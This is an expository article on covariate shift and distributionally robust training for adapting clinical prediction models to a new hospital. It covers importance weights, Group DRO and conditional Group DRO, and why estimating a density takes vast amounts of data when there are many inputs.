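# Covariate shift and the cost of modelling input distributions when robust training is adapted to a new population

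## Populations, inputs and importance weights

Covariate shift occurs when some inputs to a prediction model are more common in a new population than in the one it was trained on, but cases with the same inputs have the same chances of each outcome in both. Statisticians call these inputs covariates. The shift can increase even a good model's average error. For example, if a model predicts less accurately for elderly patients than for younger ones, its average error will be higher at a hospital with a larger share of elderly patients, even though the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same.

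A standard correction is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new population. This requires knowing how much more common each combination of inputs is in the new population than in the old. Estimating that takes a great deal of data when each case has dozens or thousands of inputs. Robust training, which prepares a model for several possible populations at once, only sometimes requires this knowledge.

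A team typically has records with known outcomes from several groups, say five hospitals, and wants to predict the same outcome at a sixth. The sixth hospital can share its patients' charts but has so far recorded few or no outcomes. Machine-learning researchers call the known outcomes labels, and records that include them labelled data.

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, tested how well models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, transfer between one Swiss and two American collections of intensive care records, covering 216,536 stays. Of the 48 measurements they followed over time, between 18 and 29 differed significantly in all of mean, variance, minimum and maximum, depending on which two collections they compared. They scored each model by the probability that it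 ranks a random case of sepsis above a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A neural network trained on one of the American collections scored 0.676 on the Swiss patients. The same kind of network scored 0.748 when trained on all the Swiss training data, but only 0.567 when trained on 5% of it. A hospital with few labels therefore has good reason to borrow a model, even though it would do better with one trained on plenty of its own data. We can't tell from these scores how much of that gap is due to covariate shift, since the hospitals also differ in their clinical protocols and in how they label sepsis.

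### Expected loss in two populations

Write x for the inputs of a case, y for its outcome and f for the model. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong a single prediction is, for example by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of ℓ over a whole population. Nobody has the whole population, so developers usually train by empirical risk minimisation: from some class of models, they pick the f with the smallest average loss on their n labelled examples,

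(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For any fixed f, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss in the source population, which supplied the labelled data. But the team cares about the target population, where it means to use the model. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when inputs follow different distributions in the two populations, the average becomes a biased estimate of the target loss, and the model that minimises it may do poorly in the target population.

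### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Let p be the source distribution and q the target. The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes from p to q.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from a person's recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but if we ignore passive smoking, as Storkey does, it does not change the risk for a person with given habits. Medical statisticians call this case-mix shift, as in Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues' *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction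 models* (2025).

Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a model trained in August to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January, the model is flagging 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it. This differs from covariate shift because p(y|x) changes. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. A patient with the shadow has about a 2% chance of pneumonia when prevalence is 0.1%, and about a 49% chance when prevalence is 5%. Reweighting by x alone cannot correct for this change.

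Label shift is also much easier to correct. The correction uses q(y)/p(y), which is one number per diagnosis. Lipton and colleagues estimate those numbers by running an existing classifier on unlabelled target cases and solving a linear system with one equation per diagnosis. Correcting covariate shift requires a ratio at every possible x, and x may be an entire image. In the special cases where both assumptions hold, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends methods built for label shift because labels tend to have few dimensions and inputs tend to have many.

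Under conditional shift, p(y|x) itself changes, and not merely because some outcome has become more common. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a sepsis-alert model from the software company Epic Systems. In April 2020 the hospital switched the model off because it was raising spurious alerts. Covid-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues mention changes in patient demographics as well, so even this example is not a pure one. (Terminology varies here. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) keeps "conditional shift" for changes in p(x|y), and calls a change in p(y|x) "concept shift".)

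The kind of shift a team faces depends partly on what its records contain. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists standards of care, intensity of follow-up and unmeasured biological factors among the reasons the relation between predictors and outcome can differ between medical centres. If patients at two hospitals differ in some cause of disease that neither hospital records, p(y|x) will differ between them. If the hospitals recorded that cause, the same difference between patients could be covariate shift.

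The direction of causation can also suggest which kind of shift to expect. Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work by Schölkopf, associate covariate shift with predicting effects from causes (cancer from smoking) and label shift with predicting causes from effects (pneumonia from a cough). By that test, some common examples of covariate shift seem doubtful. Liu and colleagues, for instance, describe hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. That may well be true in ordinary times, but not if one of the hospitals has an outbreak.

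### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose the shift really is covariate shift. Define the density ratio, or importance weight, as w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the target density of an input divided by its source density. Then

target loss = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x) p(y|x) dy dx = ∫∫ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) p(x) p(y|x) dy dx = source average of w(x) ℓ(f(x), y).

The middle step only multiplies and divides by p(x). Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state the identity for any integrable function of x and y, so it applies to a rate of missed diagnoses as well as to a squared error.

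A small example shows the arithmetic. The only input is an age band, and the model does worse on old patients.

| Age band | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Old | 20% | 60% | 3 | 0.3 |

In the source population the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. In the target population it is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22, over 50% higher, although the model's expected loss on each kind of patient is unchanged. Weighting the source patients by 0.5 and 3 gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.22, so the team can obtain the target loss without any target labels. The weights average 1 over the source (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1), as density ratios must. The old patients make up a fifth of the source data but carry three fifths of the total weight.

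The calculation rests on two premises. The first is that the distribution of y given x is the same in both populations. Suppose older patients receive worse care at the new hospital, and the model's loss on them there is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The true target loss is then 0.34, but the weighted source average is still 0.22. Detecting this error requires target labels, which the data lack. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that one cannot test this premise directly from the observable data in such a setting. A team that adopts it is relying on its knowledge of the disease and the hospitals.

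The other premise is that the target contains no inputs that the source lacks, so p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. Mathematicians call this absolute continuity. Elayan and colleagues mention, as one example of case-mix shift, a model developed on adults and then applied to children. If age were among the inputs, this example would violate the premise, because the source data would contain no children to reweight.

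With the weights in hand, a developer replaces the ordinary training average by

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If w is known exactly, this is an unbiased estimate of the target loss for every fixed f, as Zhang and colleagues point out. One can minimise it to train a new model or compute it to evaluate an existing one. Ulichney and Coston focus on evaluation. They treat the prediction model as a black box and want to tell a hospital how it will perform on the hospital's patients before anyone there uses it.

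### Survey sampling and Shimodaira's weights

Survey statisticians used this kind of weighting for decades before machine learning adopted it. They call it inverse probability weighting, and it counts each respondent in proportion to one over the probability that the survey reached them. Horvitz and Thompson published an early estimator of this kind in 1952. These weights equal the importance weights up to a constant factor. If a survey of the target population above reaches 60% of the young and 10% of the old, then out of every 100 people it reaches 24 young and 6 old, which is the 80–20 split of the source data. Rescaling the weights 1/0.6 and 1/0.1 to average 1 across respondents gives the importance weights, 0.5 and 3.

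The two can also appear together. Hospitals often know an outcome only for the patients a doctor decided to test. Ulichney and Coston handle this by multiplying the density ratio by one over the probability that the outcome is observed.

A survey designer knows the sampling probabilities because they chose them. In the hospital setting, nobody chose the probabilities with which different kinds of patients ended up in the source hospitals rather than the target one, so a modeller has to do the extra work of estimating w(x) from data.

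Credit for importance weighting in prediction usually goes to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which also gave covariate shift its name. Shimodaira fitted models by maximising a weighted log-likelihood and asked which weights were best. If the model is misspecified, meaning that the class of models does not contain the true relation between x and y, the density ratio is the best weight given enough data. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve can follow it closely along only one stretch, and the weights determine which stretch. If the model is correctly specified, the ordinary unweighted fit is best. With samples of moderate size the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira derived an information criterion for finding it. In the abstract, Shimodaira equates weighting by the density ratio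 with the pseudo-maximum likelihood estimation used in sample surveys. Shimodaira later wrote, in the closing chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume, that the weighting "was not a main contribution" of the paper, whose focus had been the criterion.

Storkey and Sugiyama disagree in the same volume about whether the weights are needed at all. Storkey argues that if the distribution of y given x never changes, a correct model of it needs no adjustment when the distribution of x does, just as other people's smoking habits don't affect one's own risk. On this view, weighting is a computational convenience that lets a simple model serve as a local approximation. Sugiyama replies that a model complex enough to be correct will often be too variable to estimate well, so developers must compare simpler ones, and comparing misspecified models without weights under covariate shift gives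 biased answers. Sugiyama's argument seems stronger for the sample sizes most hospitals have.

### Robust training and uncertainty sets

Weighting requires a particular target. A team that cannot name one, or does not trust its description of it, can use robust training instead. The team specifies a set of distributions that the target might have, called the uncertainty set, and picks the model whose expected loss is smallest under the worst distribution in the set. If the set contains every mixture of young and old patients, the worst case for the model in the table is a population of old patients only, with a loss of 0.3. Group DRO applies this idea to mixtures of known groups, but an uncertainty set need not involve groups. Globerson and colleagues, in another chapter of the 2009 volume, trained models to handle the worst-case deletion of a fixed number of inputs from each example. They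 trained a spam filter on emails from one inbox and tested it on three others, where it classified 86.6% correctly, against 77.2% for a standard support vector machine. They did not estimate how common any kind of email was in the training or test inboxes.

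## When robust training needs a model of the inputs

Robust training needs a model of the inputs when its uncertainty set fixes the target population's input distribution and varies only the outcomes given those inputs. Conditional Group DRO, a recent variant of Group DRO, does this. Robust training doesn't need such a model when the set consists of mixtures of whole groups, as in Group DRO, because each group's records already include its inputs.

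### Group DRO

Suppose a team has labelled records from K hospitals and expects the patients of a new hospital to resemble some blend of theirs. Write pₖ(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in group k, and Lₖ(f) for the expected loss of model f in that group. A blend gives group k a share λₖ, where no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, solves

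min over f of max over λ of Σ λₖ Lₖ(f).

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) state the problem in this form in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, and note that the maximum is always reached with all the weight on a single group. This is because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Group DRO therefore in effect minimises the loss of the worst-off group, even though the uncertainty set contains every blend of the groups.

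A common algorithm alternates between updating the shares and updating the model. It computes the average loss in each group, multiplies each λₖ by a factor that grows exponentially with that loss, and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Then it adjusts the model to reduce the λ-weighted loss. The only extra information it uses is each training record's group label, which is the hospital the record came from. The finished model does not need a group label for new patients.

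To see why no input density enters, suppose the target really is a blend, so that q(x, y) = Σ λₖ pₖ(x, y). Then

target loss = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) Σ λₖ pₖ(x, y) dy dx = Σ λₖ Lₖ(f).

The unweighted average loss over group k's records estimates Lₖ(f). Computing it doesn't require evaluating pₖ(x), because the records are already draws from that distribution. The groups may differ in their inputs, in their distribution of y given x, or in both. Whatever the groups' shares of the target population, the target loss is at most the largest Lₖ(f).

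A team that knows what share of the new population each group will make up does not need to train for the worst case. If a new clinic will draw 70% of its patients from one hospital's catchment area and 30% from another's, the team can minimize 0.7 L₁(f) + 0.3 L₂(f). This is also a form of reweighting, but it needs only one weight per group.

The blend assumption restricts the inputs. In any blend, the share of a given kind of patient lies between the smallest and the largest share among the groups. If between 20% and 40% of patients at each of the five hospitals are over 70, no blend of them can have 60% over 70. The team can check this without outcome data, since the new hospital's charts show its patients' ages. But passing the check on one input at a time is weak evidence that the new hospital is a blend of the five, because such blends can vary in only four independent ways, while the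 joint distribution of dozens of measurements can vary in many more.

Konti and colleagues object to a different feature of Group DRO, its use of raw losses. Some groups are harder to predict than others, for instance because their patients had fewer tests. Suppose the model's loss is 0.40 in a group where the lowest achievable loss is 0.38, and 0.25 in a group where the lowest is 0.10. Group DRO focuses training on the first group, although almost all the room for improvement is in the second. Konti and colleagues therefore subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest achievable loss, obtained by training separate models on each group and testing them on held-out patients. This takes extra computation but still requires no model of the inputs.

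### Conditional Group DRO

Group DRO makes no use of the new hospital's unlabelled charts. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, propose a version that does. The charts reveal q(x), the target's distribution of inputs, but say nothing about its distribution of y given x. So they fix q(x) and let only the other factor vary. Their uncertainty set contains every distribution of the form

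q(x) Σ λₖ pₖ(y|x),

where the shares λₖ are the same at every x. It contains the true target if the target's y given x is such a mixture. Conditional Group DRO then solves

min over f of max over λ of Σ λₖ Rₖ(f), where Rₖ(f) = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x) pₖ(y|x) dy dx.

Rₖ(f) is the loss the model would have if the target's patients had outcomes like those of patients with the same inputs in group k. No hospital has such patients. The labelled records of group k follow pₖ(x)pₖ(y|x), so averaging over them gives Lₖ(f), the loss on the wrong inputs. The importance-weighting identity, applied once per group, moves the loss to the target's inputs:

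Rₖ(f) = average over group k of wₖ(x) ℓ(f(x), y), where wₖ(x) = q(x)/pₖ(x).

The weight has the same numerator for every group but a different denominator, so five hospitals with different patients require five density ratios.

The method assumes less about outcomes than ordinary importance weighting does, because each group keeps its own distribution of y given x and the identity only computes what that distribution would imply for other patients. But it assumes more about inputs, because each group on its own must contain every kind of patient in the target. If one of the five groups were a children's hospital, the method would fail for a target with adult patients, even if the other four had treated thousands of adults.

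Without covariate shift, pₖ(x) = q(x) in every group, so all the ratios equal 1 and Rₖ(f) = Lₖ(f). Guo and colleagues point out that the two uncertainty sets are then the same, so ordinary Group DRO gives the same model and estimating the ratios has no benefit.

We can estimate Rₖ(f) either with a density ratio or by fitting an outcome model to each group and using it to predict the missing outcomes on the target's charts. Guo and colleagues start from outcome models and use density ratios to correct the models' errors. They use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the outcome that occurred. For a linear classifier, this loss splits into two parts. One depends only on the inputs, so we can compute it from the unlabelled charts. The other depends on group k only through the average, over the target's patients, of each input multiplied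 by the probability of the outcome. With 20 inputs and a yes-or-no outcome, that is 20 numbers per group. Correcting these numbers still uses a density ratio that is a function of all 20 inputs.

Guo and colleagues' theory assumes that the smallest group has far more labelled records than the cube of the number of inputs, which is 8,000 for 20 inputs, and that there are many more unlabelled target records than labelled source records. The first condition may be stricter than necessary in practice, because in one of their simulations with 20 inputs, the error shrank at the predicted rate with only 200 to 2,000 records per group. The second could be a problem for a small new hospital that borrows a model from large ones.

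### An example with two groups

One binary input is enough to show how the two methods can give different results. The input x is 1 if a patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. The team has one candidate model f and two groups, A and B.

| Group | Loss at x = 0 | Loss at x = 1 | Share with x = 1 | Loss on the group's own inputs | Loss on the target's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
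| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

In the target population, half the patients have diabetes. On their own inputs, group A has a loss of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 and group B has a loss of 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.21, so Group DRO treats B as the worst group. On the target's inputs, A's distribution of y given x leads to a loss of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 and B's leads to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25, so A is the worst group.

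Group A looked good because the patients on whom the model fails are rare there. The density ratio for A is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, at x = 0 and 0.5/0.1 = 5 at x = 1. Each of A's few diabetic patients therefore counts five times, and their high loss dominates the average. For B the two weights are swapped.

This can change which model the team picks. A second model might have a loss of 0.3 instead of 0.5 on A's diabetic patients, 0.25 instead of 0.2 on B's, and the same losses as the first model on everyone else. On the groups' own inputs, its losses are 0.12 for A and 0.255 for B, so Group DRO selects the first model, whose worst loss is 0.21. On the target's inputs, the second model's losses are 0.20 and 0.275, so conditional Group DRO selects it over the first model, whose worst loss there is 0.30.

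The team may not need an accurate density ratio to get the ordering right. If a share t of the target has diabetes, the first model's loss is 0.1 + 0.4t under A's outcomes and 0.3 − 0.1t under B's. These losses are equal at t = 0.4, so any higher estimate of t identifies A as the worst group, although the size of the loss still depends on t.

### How the two methods compared in simulation

Guo and colleagues compared conditional Group DRO with Group DRO and with a single model trained on the pooled source records. They simulated two source groups with the same input distribution, consisting of four independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, the means were −1, −1, 1 and 1. The outcome was binary and followed a logistic model, with coefficients of −0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 in one group and 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2 in the other. The first two inputs therefore had effects in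 opposite directions in the two groups, while the last two had the same effects in both. The simulation used 4,000 labelled source records and 10,000 unlabelled target records, and the first group's share of the labelled records varied from 10% to 90%.

Conditional Group DRO had the lowest worst-case loss at every share. The pooled model's result depended heavily on which group supplied more records, while both robust methods were stable.

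The set-up made the difference between the groups matter more in the target data than in the source data. At the centre of the source data, both groups' true models give a patient a 50% chance of the outcome, but at the centre of the target data, one gives 77% and the other 17%. Group DRO trains mostly on patients for whom the two models give similar probabilities.

The ranking is weak evidence, because Guo and colleagues scored all three methods by the worst case over conditional Group DRO's own uncertainty set. Conditional Group DRO minimises that score, so with unlimited data no other method could do better. The simulation shows that errors in the estimated density ratios did not cancel the advantage, but these ratios were easy to estimate. The two input distributions were normal with the same variances, and their ratio is exp(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2). Its logarithm is linear in the inputs,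 which is the form fitted by logistic regression, the method they used. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since both groups' inputs had mean 0 and no mixture of them could resemble the target.

A further simulation moved every target mean to 0.5 and gave each group between 500 and 5,000 labelled records. Group DRO again had the higher worst-case loss. Without the shift, the two methods were nearly identical, as the algebra predicts.

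### From maximin effects to multi-source adaptation

Conditional Group DRO grew out of work on regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced the maximin effect in 2015 for data from several groups, each with its own linear relation between inputs and outcome. As Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, restates it, the maximin effect is the coefficient vector β that maximises

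the smallest value, over groups k, of E[Y²] − E[(Y − Xᵀβ)²],

where both averages are over group k. When outcomes have mean zero, this quantity is the variance that the model explains, so the maximin effect explains as much as possible in the group where it explains least.

If a single input has mean 0 and variance 1, and its true coefficient in a group is b, then a model with coefficient β has an explained variance of 2bβ − β² in that group. If two groups have coefficients of 2 and 0.5, the lower of their explained variances is highest at β = 0.5. If the coefficients are 2 and −1, any nonzero β makes the explained variance negative in one of the groups, so the maximin effect is 0. The maximin effect keeps only what the groups agree on. Guo used this property to look for genetic variants whose effects on the growth of yeast colonies keep the same sign across different media.

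Noise in the outcome cancels out of the explained variance because it adds the same amount to both terms. A group therefore no longer looks worst merely because its outcomes are noisy, which answers part of the objection to raw losses. Conditional Group DRO compares raw cross-entropy losses, so it lacks this protection.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition of the maximin effect evaluates each group on its own inputs. Guo evaluated every group on the target's inputs instead and called the result the covariate shift maximin effect. He assumed that the target's distribution of y given x is a mixture of the groups' distributions. The mixture's shares can't be estimated from unlabelled data, so he took the worst case over them. Conditional Group DRO later used the same uncertainty set for classification. If the groups and the target all have the same input distribution, Guo's definition reduces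 to the original one.

Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) then removed the need for linear models in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They proved that the robust model is a weighted average of the groups' own models, Σ λₖ fₖ(x), if the class of allowed models is convex and contains each fₖ. Here fₖ(x) is the average outcome in group k for patients with inputs x, and the weights λₖ minimise the average of (Σ λₖ fₖ(x))² over the target's inputs. Hospitals can therefore fit their models separately, using methods such as random forests or neural networks, and pass on the models without the patient records. The team then runs the models on the target's charts and solves a small quadratic problem to find the weights. In this simple form, the method needs unlabelled inputs from the target and an outcome model for each group, but no density ratio.

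Training for the worst case over all possible shares can be very conservative. Wang and colleagues let the team restrict the shares to a region around a prior guess. A smaller region gives more accurate predictions if it contains the true shares, but the guarantee no longer holds if it doesn't.

Zijian Guo is an author of all the work in this line since 2020. A separate group, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), applies a similar uncertainty set to images in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They fit a classifier to each source, run the classifiers on the unlabelled target images, and average the predicted class probabilities using adversarially chosen weights. They train the final model on these averages, so they don't need a density ratio either. Their method also lets the features of each target image move a short distance in the worst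 direction, in case a small target sample misrepresents the target population.

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. Models were trained on three combinations of bird and background and tested on the fourth, with 56 unlabelled target images. A standard model trained on the source data scored 48.4%, Group DRO 61.4% and the proposed method 87.3%. Group DRO with labelled target data reached 90.6%. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the misleading clue, the proposed method scored only 7.5%, against 73.1% for Group DRO with labelled target data.

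Kim and colleagues had tuned their method with ten labelled target examples per class. Without those labels it scored 83.3% on Waterbirds and 4.9% on the digits. The experiments are also a poor test of mixing distinct groups, because the ten "sources" were random subsamples of a single data set. If all ten classifiers rely on colour, every mixture of them does too, which may be why the method did badly on the digits.

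### When the target's outcomes are no mixture of the groups'

All these methods assume that some fixed mixture of the groups' distributions of y given x matches the target's. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (Zhan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail even when the target is an exact mixture of the groups.

Suppose that in the example above, half the target's patients come from group A's population and half from group B's. The share with diabetes is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, as before. But 90% of the target's patients without diabetes come from A, and 90% of those with diabetes come from B. The target's y given x is mostly A's at x = 0 and mostly B's at x = 1, and no fixed pair of shares can reproduce that. In general, the share of group k among patients with inputs x is

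λₖ pₖ(x) / Σⱼ λⱼ pⱼ(x),

which varies with x whenever the groups' inputs differ.

The first model's true loss in this target is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.175. Conditional Group DRO allows only for losses between 0.25 and 0.30, so it overestimates the loss and may sacrifice accuracy to guard against outcomes that will not occur. It can also underestimate the loss. If the new hospital treats its diabetic patients as A does and the others as B does, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40, well above the supposed worst case of 0.30.

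The best method therefore depends on how the target population arose. If its patients come from the existing groups and keep those groups' outcome patterns, whole-group blends describe it better. Zhan and colleagues intend this approach for people of mixed ancestry, whose genetic profiles may resemble a mixture of several populations. If the new hospital has its own mix of patients but follows one of the existing hospitals' treatment protocols, it makes more sense to fix the inputs and mix the distributions of y given x.

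When the target is a blend of whole groups but the shares are unknown, the unlabelled charts can help to estimate them. In the two-group example, the team can work out the shares from the target's diabetes rate alone. If 50% of the target has diabetes, A and B each contribute half. With many inputs, Zhan and colleagues estimate the ratio rₖ(x) of each group's input density to that of a common reference population, such as all the source records pooled. They then choose the shares λₖ that maximise the average of log Σ λₖ rₖ(x) over the target's charts. The ratios are estimated from the source hospitals' data, which may be plentiful, so the target sample is needed only to estimate one share per group. This method therefore suits a small new hospital better than conditional Group DRO, which needs abundant target data.

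Zhan and colleagues use an uncertainty set that mixes the estimated blend with an adversarial fixed mixture of the groups' distributions of y given x. The adversarial part has a weight of at most s. At s = 0 they use only the estimated blend, and at s = 1 the method approaches Guo's covariate shift maximin effect. In the example, the first model's worst-case loss at s = 0.2 would be 0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.20. A few target labels can help the team choose s.

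Another approach drops mixtures and requires only that the target's distribution of y given x be close to the source's. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) do this with a single source population in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They use two reference distributions, or anchors. The first is the source. The second combines the target's inputs with the source's y given x, which is what the target would be under pure covariate shift. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of both anchors.

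The density ratio enters through the second anchor. Let r be the density of a candidate distribution divided by that of the source, and let w(x) be the target input density divided by the source input density. The candidate's distance from the source is the source average of φ(r), where φ is a penalty that is zero at 1 and grows as r moves away from 1. Its distance from the second anchor is the source average of w(x) φ(r/w(x)), possibly with a different φ. Computing this second distance requires w(x), and the method uses the unlabelled target data only to estimate that ratio. One choice of penalties reduces the influence of very large ratios by a logarithmic factor but does not bound it.

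This approach replaces the mixture assumption with the assumption that the true target lies within both distances, which is equally hard to check. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar acknowledge that unlabelled target data cannot verify it. Their finite-sample guarantees cover a simpler weighting scheme that ignores the loss, not the robust estimator.

Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, likewise use unlabelled target data only to estimate a density ratio. They predict a range for the unknown costs in a decision problem and choose the decision that does best under the worst costs in that range. They weight source examples by the ratio so that the range covers the true costs in, say, 90% of target cases. If the ratio is known exactly, the error in that coverage is at most (largest weight / smallest weight) / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of examples used to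 set the range. With weights of 5 and 0.56, as in the two-group example, 899 examples keep the error within about one percentage point. The guarantee is weaker when the ratio is estimated.

The table shows what a team must estimate, depending on what it knows about the target and what it is willing to assume.

| Known about the target | Assumption | Method | What the team must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
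| Nothing | It is a blend of whole groups | Group DRO | The average loss in each group |
| Group shares | It is a blend of whole groups | Group losses averaged with those shares | The average loss in each group |
| Unlabelled inputs | It is a blend of whole groups, at least roughly | The method of Zhan and colleagues | Density ratios between the groups, one share per group, and an outcome model for each group |
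| Unlabelled inputs | Its y given x is a fixed mixture of the groups' | Conditional Group DRO, as in Guo and colleagues | A density ratio and an outcome model for each group |
| Unlabelled inputs | Its y given x is close to that of a single source | Doubly anchored DRO, as in Kepplinger and Vidyashankar | One density ratio; the team also has to choose the two distances |
| Unlabelled inputs and some labels | It is a blend of whole groups, at least roughly | The method of Zhan and colleagues, with s tuned on the labels | The same as without labels, plus the size of the uncertainty set |

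## Why estimating a density takes so much data

Conditional Group DRO needs a density ratio for every source group. The obvious way to get one is to estimate the target density q(x) and the source density p(x) separately, then divide. This works well with one or two input variables, but it can take millions of records with ten and more than anyone could collect with a hundred, unless the data have structure that makes the problem easier.

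### Kernel density estimates

The density at a point is the share of the population in a small region around it, divided by the size of the region. If 2% of a hospital's patients are between 70 and 71 years old, the density of age there is about 0.02 per year. A team can therefore estimate a density by counting the records near x. A kernel density estimate does this with a count that gives closer records more weight:

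p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h) / h^d.

Here n is the number of records and d is the number of inputs. The kernel K is a bump with a total volume of 1, such as a normal density, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, describes the estimate as a sum of bumps, one centred on each record.

The bandwidth matters much more than the shape of the bump. Silverman drew 200 values from a density with two peaks and tried three bandwidths. The estimate has spurious wiggles that come from the particular 200 values if the bandwidth is too small, and it merges the two peaks into one if the bandwidth is too large.

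The wiggles come from variance, so they would look different with a fresh sample. The merged peaks come from bias, because the estimate averages the density over a neighbourhood, and that average is wrong at the peak no matter how many records there are. A narrower neighbourhood reduces the bias but contains fewer records, which increases the variance.

### How the error depends on the number of inputs

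With many inputs, a neighbourhood that is narrow in every input contains very few records. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and the records are spread evenly. A neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each input's range contains 10% of the records with one input, 1% with two, and one in ten billion with ten. The sepsis study described in the first section had 216,536 intensive care stays, so with ten evenly spread inputs such a neighbourhood would almost certainly be empty. To contain 1% of the records, a neighbourhood would have to cover 63% of each input's range with ten inputs and 95% with 100, so patients counted as "nearby" could differ widely on any input.

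We can turn this into a rate. Consider all densities with b bounded derivatives, where a larger b means a smoother density. Carnegie Mellon University's *Density Estimation*, a set of lecture notes, shows that the bias of a suitable kernel estimate is at most a constant times h^b. The variance is at most a constant divided by n h^d, which is roughly the number of records in the neighbourhood. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so leaving out constants it is

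h^(2b) + 1/(n h^d).

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks. Apart from constants, their sum is smallest when they are equal, at h = n^(−1/(2b+d)). The error then falls as n^(−2b/(2b+d)) as the sample grows. With b = 2, this rate is n^(−0.8) for one input variable, n^(−0.29) for ten and n^(−0.04) for a hundred.

No other method has a better rate over the whole class, because every estimator has an expected error of at least a constant times n^(−2b/(2b+d)) on some density with b bounded derivatives. Statisticians call this the minimax rate because it is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

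A rough argument for the limit starts with a uniform density on a space divided into boxes of width h. Each box gets a small ripple that raises the density on one side and lowers it on the other, with the direction chosen by a coin toss. For the density to keep b bounded derivatives, the ripple can be at most about h^b high. Working out its direction takes about 1/h^(2b) records, and the box contains about n h^d. At h = n^(−1/(2b+d)) the two are equal, so any method will get the direction wrong in a substantial share of the boxes. Each mistake produces a squared error of about h^(2b), which is again n^(−2b/(2b+d)). The argument doesn't depend on kernels, so the limit also holds for neural networks.

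### Sample sizes

If b = 2, all the constants are one and the target squared error is 0.01, the required sample size n satisfies n^(−4/(4+d)) = 0.01, which gives n = 10^((4+d)/2). Each additional input therefore multiplies the required sample by about 3.2. The table compares these results with classic figures from Silverman's book, which uses a different standard of accuracy.

| Inputs | Records for a squared error of 0.01 (b = 2, constants set to one) | Records in Silverman's table |
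|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 5 | 31,600 | 768 |
| 10 | 10 million | 842,000 |
| 48 | 10²⁶ | – |
| 100 | 10⁵² | – |

Based on the first column of the table, the sepsis study had enough stays to estimate a density over six inputs, but it tracked 48 measurements. The sample size needed for 100 inputs is larger than the number of atoms in the Earth.

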